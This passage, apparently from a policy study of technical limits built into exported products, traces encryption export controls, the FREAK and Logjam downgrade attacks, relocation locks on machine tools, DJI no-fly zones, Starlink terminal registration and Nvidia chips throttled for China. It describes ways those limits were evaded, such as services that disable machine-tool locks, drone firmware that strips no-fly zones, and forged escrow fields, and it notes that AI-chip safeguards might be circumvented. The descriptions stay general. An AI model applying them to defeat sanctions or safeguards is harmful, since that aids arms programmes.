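The contestants were outsiders who read a customer's traffic without removing the limit. The limit made the traffic readable, as its designers intended, but to the wrong people. Those who did remove the limit were on the customers' side. In June 1997 Netscape got permission to export browsers that could use strong encryption only with banks. Every exported copy of the new version therefore contained the strong ciphers, but the browser switched them on only when it connected to a server that the certificate company Verisign had specially approved.

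*Fortify for Netscape* (McKay, 1997) describes a free program from Australia that changed the browser in a few places so that it used strong ciphers with any server that had them. The program also worked on the previous version, whose encryption code did not limit key length but used 40-bit keys padded with known digits. The altered browser's encryption was as strong as the American version's. McKay had not yet seen any announcement that a foreign bank had received approval, so the public abroad may have got the banks' encryption before the banks did.

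In the cost test, Fortify reduced *C* to the time it takes to download a file. McCullagh (1998) reported in *Fortification* that one Netscape programmer worried the company might lose its export licence. There is no count of how many people used Fortify. Most Netscape users abroad probably never heard of it, and some had no reason to look for it because they didn't know about the encryption limit.

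### Lotus Notes and the 24 bits

Lotus, a subsidiary of IBM, tried to give its foreign customers more protection without breaking the rule. From January 1996, the international edition of Notes, its e-mail and document software, used 64-bit keys but gave 24 of the bits to the US government. Each message carried those 24 bits in a separate field, encrypted with a public key that the government had supplied, so only the government could read them. The government then had to search for the other 40 bits, while anyone else had to search for all 64, which took about 17 million (2²⁴) times as much work.

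Kaufman (1996), an engineer on Notes, explained how Lotus made it harder for customers to strip out the field. The receiving program knew the whole key, so it could encrypt the 24 bits again with the government's public key and compare the result with what had arrived. If the field was missing or wrong, the program refused to decrypt the message. A customer who altered only their own copy therefore could not send readable messages to anyone with an ordinary one. Kaufman admitted that software alone could not prevent tampering entirely. Even so, the restriction was harder to remove than Netscape's, because both parties needed an altered copy.

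The arrangement caused trouble because some customers had not known about it. *Secret Swedish E-Mail Can Be Read by the U.S.A* (Laurin and Froste, 1997) found that Notes users in Sweden included 349 members of parliament, defence department staff and 15,000 tax officials. The department's head of data security had not known that the Americans held part of the keys. Swedish companies also objected, partly because they feared leaks from inside American agencies.

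Lotus had announced the scheme publicly. Kaufman (1999) called it the best deal the company could negotiate with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, and said it made Notes safer against everyone else, which seems correct. The product's developer, Ray Ozzie, had called the scheme a short-term solution, and customers had been telling Lotus that it could no longer claim to be secure with 40-bit keys, according to IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996).

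### Signed modules in Windows

Microsoft Windows let programs call on separate encryption modules, so that each program did not need its own encryption code. If foreign customers could plug in any module, they could get around the short key in Microsoft's by using a stronger one. American officials watched such components closely. Even the 1998 rule that ended the licence requirement for 56-bit products going to most countries kept it for chips, toolkits and linkable modules, according to the US Department of Commerce.

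Windows loaded an encryption module only if it carried Microsoft's digital signature, a number Microsoft computed from the module with a private key. Windows checked the signature with a matching public key stored in the operating system. This let Microsoft refuse to sign a strong module for a customer who had no right to it.

Nobody could forge the signature, but the public key used to check it was on the customer's disk. In 1999 Andrew Fernandes, of the Canadian security firm Cryptonym, reported that Windows contained a second checking key and that users could replace it with one of their own. Windows would then accept modules they had signed, so the export limit depended on data that users could overwrite. The discovery became famous because Microsoft's programmers had labelled the second key "_NSAKEY". Microsoft said that it was a backup key and that the NSA did not have it.

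### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip was the only design of the period that put the limit in sealed hardware. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) traces it to a telephone encryption device that AT&T announced in 1992. The government feared that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded AT&T to replace the device's encryption with the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed. In return, the government agreed to buy many of the devices, which cost over $1,000 each. Manufacturers could also freely export products with the chip, although it used a strong 80-bit key.

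Each chip had its own built-in key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a field containing that call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators who recorded the call could ask the agencies for their halves, combine them and decrypt the call. To stop people from leaving out the field, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a valid one. The chip's casing protected its secret algorithms from inspection.

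Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, borrowed a card from the NSA that contained a closely related chip and studied how it checked the field. The receiving chip did not have the sender's built-in key, so it could not verify the field's contents. It could only test a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. Blaze found in 1994 that a user could try made-up fields until one passed by chance. The two chips would then communicate normally, with encryption that the government could not read. This method did not require opening the sealed casing, and the processors that now guard AI models' weights might also be evaded without being opened.

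NIST, the US standards agency, pointed out in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the trick took about 28 minutes, too long to wait at the start of a telephone call. That answer is reasonable for telephones, but a half-hour wait matters much less for an encrypted file. Government researchers had known of the weakness and accepted it. NIST also observed that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would probably do something simpler, such as using a device without the chip.

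That concession did more damage than the checksum. Clipper was voluntary, and encryption software cost almost nothing to copy, so few people had a reason to buy an expensive chip whose encryption the government could unlock. Only AT&T released a full product based on it. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even with a secure checksum, because of the cost and because a central store of everyone's keys would attract thieves.

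### Foreign products and the end of the limits

Customers abroad also had alternatives to American software. Eric Young, who helped break the 1995 session, had co-written SSLeay, a free Australian package with full-strength web encryption. A British company was already selling a 128-bit web server. American authors could also export source code in printed books, which the rules did not cover. Volunteers in Europe scanned the published source code of PGP, an American e-mail encryption program, and turned it back into software.

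President Clinton's administration knew about the foreign competition but did not consider it reason enough to lift export controls. The order quoted in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) stated that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products were available. It also kept evidence about those products out of court and public view, because discussing it might reveal classified information.

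The same rule let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with "key recovery", a successor to Clipper's scheme that would let officials with legal authority read the encrypted contents. Companies had to show progress every six months to keep the permission. Six months after the rule took effect, volunteers in a public contest broke a 56-bit key by searching for about four months with tens of thousands of computers. By the end of 1998, the government let companies export 56-bit encryption to all but seven countries without making this promise.

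The main loosening of US export controls on encryption came on 14 January 2000 (Federal Register, 2000). The new rule lifted those controls from mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, and it let companies sell stronger retail products to most of the world after a technical review. Windows 2000 was the first platform Microsoft shipped abroad with 128-bit encryption under the new rules, and the company also gave away upgrades for older products. In 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended mass-market treatment to products with keys of any length.

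The export lists still cover some encryption. Most off-the-shelf software is exempt, but Global Affairs Canada's *A Guide to Canada's Export Control List* (2025) shows that this general exemption excludes information security. Encryption has its own exemption, the Cryptography Note, which the Wassenaar members agreed to in 1998. It covers only products that are on open sale to the public, that customers can install without much help, and whose cryptographic functions "cannot easily be changed by the user".

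A product of any strength can pass this test, so it no longer keeps keys short. It is presumably meant to stop a company from getting a consumer product approved and then letting buyers turn it into something more specialised. It is more realistic than the 1992 condition, which Fortify showed could not be enforced against a determined programmer. But the note doesn't define "easily", and leaves open whether a change counts as easy once somebody else has written a program that makes it.

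### What the rules delayed

After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council concluded that the export controls had two purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, since intelligence agencies knew they would eventually be able to read less. The other was to make companies show their products to the government, which could then influence what they sold.

By that standard the rules had some success. Kaufman, who opposed them, conceded in January 1996 that no encryption system was in mass use worldwide and that most communication was still unencrypted. Blaze says the threat of prosecution discouraged companies from building strong encryption into their products and standards. For the web, the delay lasted about five years, from the first commercial browsers with encryption in the mid-1990s until the government relaxed the rules in 2000. For other mass-market software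 it lasted perhaps eight years, counting from the 1992 rule, although some of that delay would have happened anyway because early customers cared little about security.

An agency that eavesdrops on large numbers of people benefits from weak default encryption even if anyone can change it, because most people don't. Fortify hardly reduced that benefit. The export rules were much less effective against a spy or criminal who sought out a strong program.

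The amount of intelligence the delay produced is secret, but some police figures are public. Blaze cites the official American wiretap report for 2010, when investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could usually find an unencrypted copy on somebody's computer. Ten years after the liberalisation, the police had at least not suffered the losses that officials had predicted. This is weak evidence about foreign intelligence, where agents can't serve a warrant on a company or seize a laptop.

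### FREAK and Logjam

The export limit continued to cause harm after it ended. When a browser opens a secure page, it sends the server a list of encryption methods and the server picks one. In the 1990s the designers of this protocol included export-grade methods so that American servers could connect with foreign browsers. Hardly anyone needed these methods after 2000, but many servers continued to accept them.

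In March 2015 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues at the French institute INRIA announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server could change the opening messages to request export-grade encryption, and the server would then send a 512-bit RSA key. Modern browsers should have rejected the key, but many, including Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome on Android, accepted it because of programming errors. The attacker could then factor the key and read or alter the traffic.

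Factoring a weak key took several hours on ordinary rented computers. Researchers broke the key of the NSA's public website for about 100 dollars, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). Servers usually kept the same weak key until someone restarted them, so breaking one key could expose many visitors.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily to count the servers that still accepted export-grade RSA.

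| Servers | 3 March 2015 | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Secure servers at the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

The first figure overstates how many separate organisations were careless. According to the Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability*, Matthew Green, a cryptographer who coordinated the disclosure, thought most of these servers belonged to content networks such as Akamai, which deliver pages for other companies. A few companies could therefore fix a large share of the problem within days. The popular domains had more separate owners and improved slowly. The domains still exposed on 10 March included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

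Logjam, which researchers announced two months later, attacked Diffie-Hellman, another way to agree on a key. It did not depend on a programming error in the browser. In Diffie-Hellman, both sides use a public prime number *p* and a public base *g*. The browser picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *g*ᵃ is divided by *p*. The server does the same with its own secret *b*. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and divides by *p*, and both get the same remainder. With *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *a* = 3 and *b* = 7, they send 10 and 17 and both get 14. An eavesdropper has to work back from 10 or 17 to one of the secrets, which is easy here but very hard for a large prime.

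Export-grade versions used primes of at most 512 bits. The server signed the numbers it sent but not the name of the method, so an attacker could pass off export-grade numbers as ordinary ones. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues showed that most of the computation needed to break such a connection depends only on the prime. After about a week of calculations for one prime, they could break each connection that used it in about a minute.

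The attack was practical because servers shared primes, so an attacker could do the main computation once for a prime and reuse it against every server that used that prime. Of the million most popular domains, 539,000 had secure sites, and 8.4% of those accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman. Of these vulnerable sites, 92% used one of two primes. In the cost table for built-in limits, this again falls in the column for work that one person does once for every copy, though here an attacker does the work and the copies belong to other people.

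Both studies counted vulnerable servers rather than actual attacks, and an attacker also needed a position on the network between the victim and the server. Programmers share the blame with the export rules, because they left the old methods switched on long after the law stopped requiring them. David Adrian, who worked on both studies, told Threatpost (2016) that the team had not expected to find anyone still supporting export-grade encryption. The more common of the two weak primes, used by about 564,000 servers with trusted certificates, first appeared in the Apache web server in 2005, five years after the export rules were relaxed.

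## Machine tools, drones and satellite terminals that the seller can lock, from 2001

Netscape could not control what customers abroad did with its browser after shipping it. To keep some control over their products, some Japanese machine tool makers from 2001 sold machines that stop working when somebody moves them and restart only with a code from the maker.

### What a precise machine tool can make

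A machine tool cuts metal into parts. A lathe spins the metal against a blade, and a mill moves a spinning cutter against the metal. C4ADS's *War Machine* (2024), an American research group's study of Russian arms factories, explains that a computerised control unit converts a program into electrical signals. These signals drive the motors and control exactly how the cutter and the metal move relative to each other. The best machines are accurate to about a thousandth of a millimetre and can make the same part repeatedly around the clock.

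Car factories need this precision, and so do makers of missile engines and guidance systems. Japan's trade ministry, METI, cites machine tools as an example of a dual-use good in its export control briefing *安全保障貿易管理の最近の動向* (2025), because they can make cars or the centrifuges that enrich uranium. A centrifuge spins so fast that a small error in the shape of its rotor can shake it apart.

Machine tool exports also caused disputes during the Cold War. *High end CNC machines lock down when moved*, a thread on an electronics forum, quotes an account of the best-known case. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union eight computer-guided mills for ship propellers between 1982 and 1984. The United States maintained that the mills made Soviet submarines much harder to detect.

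Computer control added another worry, because people can share the program for making a part without supplying the machine. Vernyi's *Machine Tools as WMDs* discusses a newspaper report that Abdul Qadeer Khan, the founder of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, had offered machining programs for nuclear weapon parts. A buyer would still need a machine accurate enough to make them.

### A machine that locks when it moves

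Marubeni Citizen-Cincom fitted relocation detectors to machines for Asian countries in 2001 and made them standard on all its new machines in April 2007. Yamazaki Mazak, a larger maker, announced in December 2007 that it had begun fitting them to every machine it built, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007). In June of that year, Mitutoyo, a Japanese maker of measuring instruments, had been in court over illegal exports. It was fined about $350,000 and banned from exporting certain products for three years, and four former executives received prison sentences. The case may have influenced Mazak's decision, although Mazak described the detectors as its president's personal initiative, and no law required them.

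The German-Japanese company DMG Mori checks a machine's location twice in its procedure for unlocking it. The company calls this procedure a safeguard against unauthorised sale or a customer's bankruptcy. DMG Mori's *Export Control* gives the steps.

1. The detector registers a move, and the machine will not run.
2. Export-control staff at the company register the GPS position where the machine is supposed to go, and the name of the employee who will visit.
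3. That employee travels to the site and takes a second GPS reading there.
4. If the two positions match, the employee can unlock the machine. Otherwise it stays locked.

The site visit is important because, if the company gave out codes by telephone, a smuggler could take a mill to Iran and claim it was in Turkey, and the company would have no way of knowing. Registering the employee's name in advance also leaves a record of who was responsible if a machine later turns up in the wrong country.

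Japan's government gradually turned this voluntary measure into a nearly official one. METI's notice *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）１に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (November 2009) defined what a detector had to do. The maker must guarantee that the detector will register a move to another factory, another building on the same site or another floor of the same building, and that the machine will then be unusable. The maker also keeps the password and needs the exporter's consent before releasing it. Before consenting, the exporter checks whether the customer has broken the written pledge that came with the licence. In return, the pledge can leave out the usual requirement to seek consent for moves within the country, as long as nobody else gets the right to own or use the machine.

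In March 2014, after dealers had repeatedly broken their pledges, METI went further and required locking detectors on controlled machines that dealers in many Asian countries wanted to stock before they had a buyer. The detectors made such sales to China and India possible for the first time, according to *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), a petition from CISTEC, a Japanese trade-security body. A reform in 2025 let exporters ship machines with detectors to some countries under a bulk licence (METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025)).

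Detectors seem to have locked some machines that customers moved without permission. In 2021, Japan's machine tool builders told METI that nearly all breaches of customers' pledges involved machine tools. They asked the ministry to stop treating a move as a breach if the detector had locked the machine, and offered photographs of the machine, its display and its serial number as proof (JMTBA and CISTEC's *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021)). They would hardly have needed this rule if detectors had never locked a moved machine. But the petition doesn't say how many machines were locked, and a customer who had disabled a detector would not have sent a photograph.

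### Western machines in Russian arms plants

Russia is the best test of these locks, because its arms industry badly needs the machines and Western makers have officially stopped supplying them. Before the war, Russia imported between 70% and 90% of its computer-controlled machine tools. Ukrainian military intelligence has identified about 1,400 Western machines at about 160 Russian weapons plants, according to StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025). DMG Mori made more of these machines than any other company.

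That is weaker evidence against relocation detection than it seems, because about 80% of the machines, or roughly 1,100, probably arrived before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, when sales were often legal. StateWatch, a Ukrainian think tank, bases this estimate on dated videos, leasing contracts and procurement records. If the maker had installed a machine at an arms plant or one of its suppliers, the machine did not need to be moved, so a relocation detector would not have been triggered. The lock checks where a machine is, so it does not stop an owner from switching from car parts to missile parts at the same site.

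The permission also does not expire, so machines that Western makers had already unlocked kept working after those makers left Russia in 2022. A lock that needed a new code every few months would have stopped the machines.

That leaves about 280 machines that probably arrived after the invasion. Nobody has published how many of the 1,400 had detectors. DMG Mori says in its description of its procedure that it fits them to all its machines, but in August 2024 it said that it was still "expanding the installation" of devices against unauthorised relocation (DMG MORI, 2024). Older machines may well have none. Kamil Galeev, an analyst of Russian industry quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Istories*, has proposed forcing makers to disclose the monitoring functions in every machine they sold to Russia, which would show how many had detectors.

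There is some evidence that these safeguards can be removed. A journalist posing as a customer contacted a Russian company that imports Western machines through fictitious sales to neighbouring countries. An employee said the company turned down orders for machines with GPS tracking, because the maker would see where they were and refuse to activate them. He also said some very rich clients had found technicians who could disable the tracking. The journalist then found a firm that promised to do this for 500,000 to a million roubles (about $5,600 to $11,200).

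This was a sales pitch, and no public inspection of an unlocked machine confirms it, but the low price is believable. In July 2025 a Russian supplier offered a builder of naval reactors two Chinese lathes for $470,000, according to Moiseienko in *How Banned Japanese CNC Machine Tools Secretly Flow Into Russia's War Machine*. At that price, disabling the lock would add between 2 and 5% to the cost of one lathe, which an arms factory would readily pay. In the cost test, the detector still has the advantage that each machine must be altered separately. The importer's refusals suggest that the detector also leads smugglers to prefer machines without one.

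Japan's government found that over 300 lathes made by the Japanese company Tsugami had gone missing after their sale to seven Chinese firms, and Ukraine's sanctions commissioner said that investigators had traced about 30 to Russia (Prots, in *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms*). Nobody could disable the lathes remotely, so Japan told Tsugami to stop selling to the buyers and stop supporting the machines in Russia. StateWatch's *“Lost” Machines* (2025) put the value of Tsugami products that reached Russia despite the sanctions at $62 million. A relocation detector works without a remote connection, so these lathes either never had one or had lost it. It seems more likely that they never had one, because tool builders had complained in 2015 that detectors made small lathes too expensive to compete.

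DMG Mori's own machines have also reached Russia. Customs data show that at least $1.2 million worth arrived from its Polish factory between the invasion and November 2024, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Machine tools for war* (2026), but the data don't show whether anyone got the machines running. Reporters at VSquare (2026) tried to arrange such a purchase through a Turkish intermediary and concluded that the sanctions were easy to evade. In Russia, a few remaining DMG Mori employees sold 122 Russian-built machines without authority, and the company says it traced three buyers, all civilian.

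C4ADS found that Russia was also getting used machines from brokers in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. One of its analysts said that Moscow was even buying Western machines that Chinese factories had received decades ago (Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production*). Machines that old were made before the detectors were introduced.

Much of the rest of Russia's supply consists of substitutes. *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia* (Steblivskyi and Liemienov) traced machines in Russian factories to Chinese and Taiwanese manufacturers, which had mostly fitted them with Japanese Fanuc controllers and occasionally with German Siemens ones. The seller had put invented brand names on the machines, and in some factories employees had covered the original logos with sheets of paper. Fanuc and Siemens can lawfully sell controllers to Chinese manufacturers,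 and the finished machine then counts as Chinese. A relocation detector in a Japanese milling machine does not affect this trade.

Companies in Russia's Almaz-Antey group, which makes air-defence systems, are also developing controllers to replace the Siemens ones in the Western machines their plants already have. The main purpose is to keep the machines running without Western support, but a new controller would presumably also remove any lock that worked through the old one. A manufacturer that copies a Western machine can leave out the detector. DMG Mori's factory in Ulyanovsk, which the Russian state took over in February 2024, exhibited copies of two Western models with a Russian controller in May 2026.

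This trade is large compared with the 1,400 machines that Ukraine has identified. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Russia received over $4 billion worth of machine tools between January 2023 and July 2024, mostly from Asian manufacturers. More than 10,000 machines came from companies in the European Union, but at an average price of about $40,000, many were probably small, simple or second-hand. Relocation detectors can explain very little of any rise or fall in that trade.

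### Lawful owners locked out

A relocation detector is a nuisance to honest companies because they move their machines too, whereas a frame-rate cap on a thermal camera hardly affects a building inspector. One American owner of a Mori Seiki mill discovered that moving it at all would shut it down until the manufacturer supplied a code. Moody, in *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products*, objected that the company could veto where customers put their own equipment, and that manufacturers were using the devices to repossess machines from lessees who had fallen behind on payments.

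Delays in unlocking machines can be expensive. *North Korea owes its nukes to the amazing, flexible CNC mill*, a discussion on another forum, quotes a post from a company whose supplier said that unlocking its eight machining centres would take a month. This is one anonymous complaint, but the manufacturers described similar problems in their 2015 petition. They said that only certain people were allowed to enter the passwords, so companies without a local service network had to fly staff out from Japan. They asked METI to exempt seven places, including Taiwan, Thailand and Singapore, and to punish the dealers who broke their pledges instead of burdening every dealer.

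*Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), a warning to users from the builders' association JMTBA, tells owners to consult the supplier before a merger, a bankruptcy sale or an evacuation from a natural disaster. If the supplier is out of reach, they should ask the manufacturer, but an owner whose manufacturer has closed may have nobody to ask. A strong enough vibration can also trip some detectors.

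Vernyi reported in *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* that Mazak accepted from the start that it might lose sales and that customers might worry about resale value. The lock therefore gives law-abiding owners a motive to remove it, and their demand creates a legitimate market for the skills that a smuggler needs.

### Flight limits in drones

DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, chose the flight limits in its drones. SpaceX and Ukraine's wartime government imposed the Starlink restrictions described below. Neither set of limits came from a control list. They are useful comparisons because DJI's limits were in software on the customer's device, while the Starlink restrictions were in a network that SpaceX ran.

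DJI's software compared a drone's GPS position with a map of forbidden zones, such as airports and prisons, and blocked flights in them. The company could add zones after the sale. In 2017 it closed most of Iraq and Syria to its drones, to stop fighters from using them as bombers (TweakTown's *Ukraine wants DJI to ground its drones used by Russia*). After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine asked DJI to ground the drones that Russian troops were flying. DJI suspended sales in both countries that April, and its spokesman told Fortune (2022) that it did not want anyone to use its drones in combat. Both armies kept getting the drones through third parties.

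In July 2023 a group of Russian programmers released "1001", an altered version of the software for DJI's Mavic 3 drone. According to Tufts University, it removed the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, and switched off the signal that lets detection equipment identify the drone. Once 1001 was installed, nobody could restore the original software.

The developers said that they had modified over 90,000 drones by August 2024. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on the Russian military, told DroneXL (2024) that he doubted the figure. By March 2025 the developers were claiming about 200,000, The Record reported. There is no independent count, and the developers have an incentive to exaggerate. Even if they inflated the total tenfold, 20,000 drones is a lot for one alteration, as the cost test predicts when people can copy the alteration.

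The Russian project freed drones from one company's control but made its own users dependent on the developers' servers. Technicians installed 1001 through terminals that had to connect to those servers. A cyberattack took the servers down in July 2025, and nobody could modify more drones until they came back. Kyiv Post describes a similar operation by Ukrainian military intelligence.

In an update on 13 January 2025, DJI itself replaced its no-fly blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can ignore, according to Mezha (2025). No export licence depended on the blocks, so DJI could remove them as easily as it had once blocked its drones from flying over Iraq.

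### Registering Starlink terminals

Customers connect to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, through a dish they own, called a terminal. Russian forces were using Starlink by 2024, and they acquired thousands of terminals through the black market in Central Asia. They mounted some on drones, which made the drones hard to jam and let operators steer them live from far away. Ukraine's army also depended on Starlink, so SpaceX could not simply switch the service off over the front (The Washington Times, 2026) and had to tell one side's terminals from the other's.

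The reports give several dates for the cut-off because it happened in stages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 31 January | The network blocks terminals moving faster than 90 km/h |
| 1 February | SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, says the steps against Russian use seem to have worked |
| 2 February | Ukraine's defence minister announces a list of approved terminals |
| 5 February | SpaceX cuts off terminals that are not registered in Ukraine |

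The 90 km/h speed cap came first because it did not require a list of registered terminals. It could separate long-range drones, which fly faster than that, from terminals in trenches. The cap worked like the old speed cut-off in satellite receivers, but the network enforced it, so altering a terminal's software would not get around it. In the second stage, according to The Insider, soldiers registered their terminals through the army's battlefield management system, and civilians registered theirs through public service centres or a government website.

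Blocking the Starlink terminals quickly affected Russian forces. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, reported that Russian communications had deteriorated, but also that Russian troops were gaining ground in several towns. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) found that the block was already weakening Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply routes. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said there were fewer Russian assaults in some areas (bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026)), but had an interest in saying so.

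The strongest evidence that the block worked is that Starlink traffic in Ukraine fell by 75% and did not recover, according to Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection*. Some of the drop may have come from Ukrainians who had not registered, but they could regain access by registering. The Russian army evidently found no easy way round the block. It laid cables instead, which Ukrainian drones attacked.

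### Depending on the seller

The Starlink block worked far better than the machine tool locks because a Starlink terminal can't connect to anything without SpaceX's satellites. A lathe contains everything it needs to cut metal, so a Russian technician who disables its lock has a complete lathe. In this respect, a hosted AI model resembles the terminal, while an AI chip with a proposed location check would be more like the lathe.

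This kind of control also lets the seller act against products that have already been diverted. SpaceX could act against smuggled terminals without finding them, and it could add a speed limit that did not exist when it sold them. Tsugami's missing lathes, in contrast, will probably work until they wear out.

In exchange, the seller takes on ongoing work. Ukraine had to update the list of approved terminals once a day, as the defence minister explained in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян*. The system was still running on 30 November 2026, when the government made registration easier by accepting a second type of serial number (24 Канал's *В Украине упростили регистрацию Starlink с помощью нового KFV-номера* (2026)).

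The seller also has to know who is asking for an unlock code. Haas Automation, a Californian machine tool maker, fitted a lock to enforce instalment payments rather than export controls. If a customer missed a payment, the machine shut down until the customer paid and entered a code. According to OFAC (2025), the US Treasury's sanctions office, Haas's Russian distributor obtained seven such codes between December 2019 and March 2022 for machines that belonged to companies under American sanctions. Without the codes, the machines would eventually have stopped. The distributor got five of them from a web portal and two directly from Haas staff. The last code was issued on 22 March 2022, nearly three weeks after Haas had announced its withdrawal from Russia and ended the distributor's contract.

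Haas had a working lock on machines in Russia's defence industry, but it issued the codes to unlock them because it had not properly checked who owned its customers. The codes, one machine and some spare parts were worth about $98,000. Haas paid just over $1 million to the Treasury and $1.5 million to the Commerce Department, and it is now adding tools that track where its machines are. The penalties give other sellers a reason to take more care, but they could also discourage sellers from keeping control of a product after the sale, since doing so creates the risk of issuing a code to the wrong customer.

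A seller's controls can also restrict lawful customers, as Ukraine found. President Zelensky said that his defence ministry had sought American approval to use Starlink over Russian territory (UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*). On 14 October 2026, an adviser to Zelensky and a prominent volunteer said that SpaceX had restricted terminals used by Ukrainian troops, which slowed the drones that relied on them. The main complaint was that SpaceX gave no warning (Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning*, 2026).

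Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the order came from the White House and concerned Starshield, the military version of the service. Reuters's sources did not say who gave the order, though one senior official said it was not the president. Two weeks later, in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, Khimich (2026) did not expect an easy resolution. The Ukrainian army had registered its terminals as the rules required, but it was no more able to override the network's restrictions than the Russians had been in February.

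## AI chips slowed down to meet export rules, from 2022

The maker of an AI chip has no control over it once it is running in a data centre. When the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China in 2022, it therefore regulated what a chip could do when it left the factory. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI models, responded by making slower versions for China.

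### The 2022 thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two conditions, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both. One was a score of at least 4,800, where

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

A chip scores exactly 4,800 if it does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The other condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting both directions.

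Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, which was 4% over the performance threshold. Its link ran at 600 GB/s, exactly the threshold for link speed, so officials probably set both thresholds with this chip in mind.

Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but a link of only 400 GB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*. The A800 met only one of the two conditions for requiring a licence, so it didn't need one. Nvidia did the same with its next chip, the H100, cutting the link from 900 to 400 GB/s and selling the slower version as the H800.

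The link matters because a large model does not fit on one chip. During training, hundreds or thousands of chips each do part of the calculation and keep exchanging results, and a chip that is waiting for data does nothing useful. At 400 GB/s instead of 600, each exchange takes 1.5 times as long. If a training run on A100s spends 10% of its time waiting for these links, the same run on A800s takes

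0.9 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05

times as long. The H800's link was slower than the H100's by a factor of 2.25, but the same calculation gives only 12.5% more time. A customer could roughly make that up by buying an eighth more chips.

### Whether anyone restored the link

The 2022 rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the faster link, so Nvidia could not comply by slowing the link with a setting that customers could change back. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, as Euronews (2022) reported. The rule did not require anyone to test this. It took a chip's speeds from the highest figures in the maker's manual or brochure.

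There was reason to doubt that the A800's limit would hold. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* compared it to a limit that Nvidia had put in its gaming cards in 2021 to make them less attractive for mining cryptocurrency. Nvidia accidentally lifted that limit on one model within weeks of its launch, in a test version of its driver software. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released a program that restored full mining speed on most of the cards.

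No public report shows that anyone has restored the link on an A800 or H800. Nvidia may have disabled the extra connections permanently in the silicon, which software can't undo. Chinese workshops rebuild Nvidia gaming cards with twice the original memory, but soldering memory onto a circuit board is much easier than repairing a connection inside a chip. A company that had restored the link would also have kept quiet. The simplest explanation is that few customers tried, because the slower link made so little difference to them.

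### The 2023 rule and the H20

After a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November, closed the gap by replacing the old thresholds and removing link speed as a criterion. A score of 4,800 or more was enough to require a licence, so both the A800 and the H800 now needed one.

The rule also added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a customer could have bought many small chips that each scored just under 4,800 and combined them. A chip that scored at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. A milder category below that covered chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters of these chips could notify the government in advance instead of applying for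 a full licence.

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fall below all of these limits. It does 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Dividing that by its area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9.

| Chip | Score | Link (GB/s) | Density | Licence under 2022 rule? | Licence under 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
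| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
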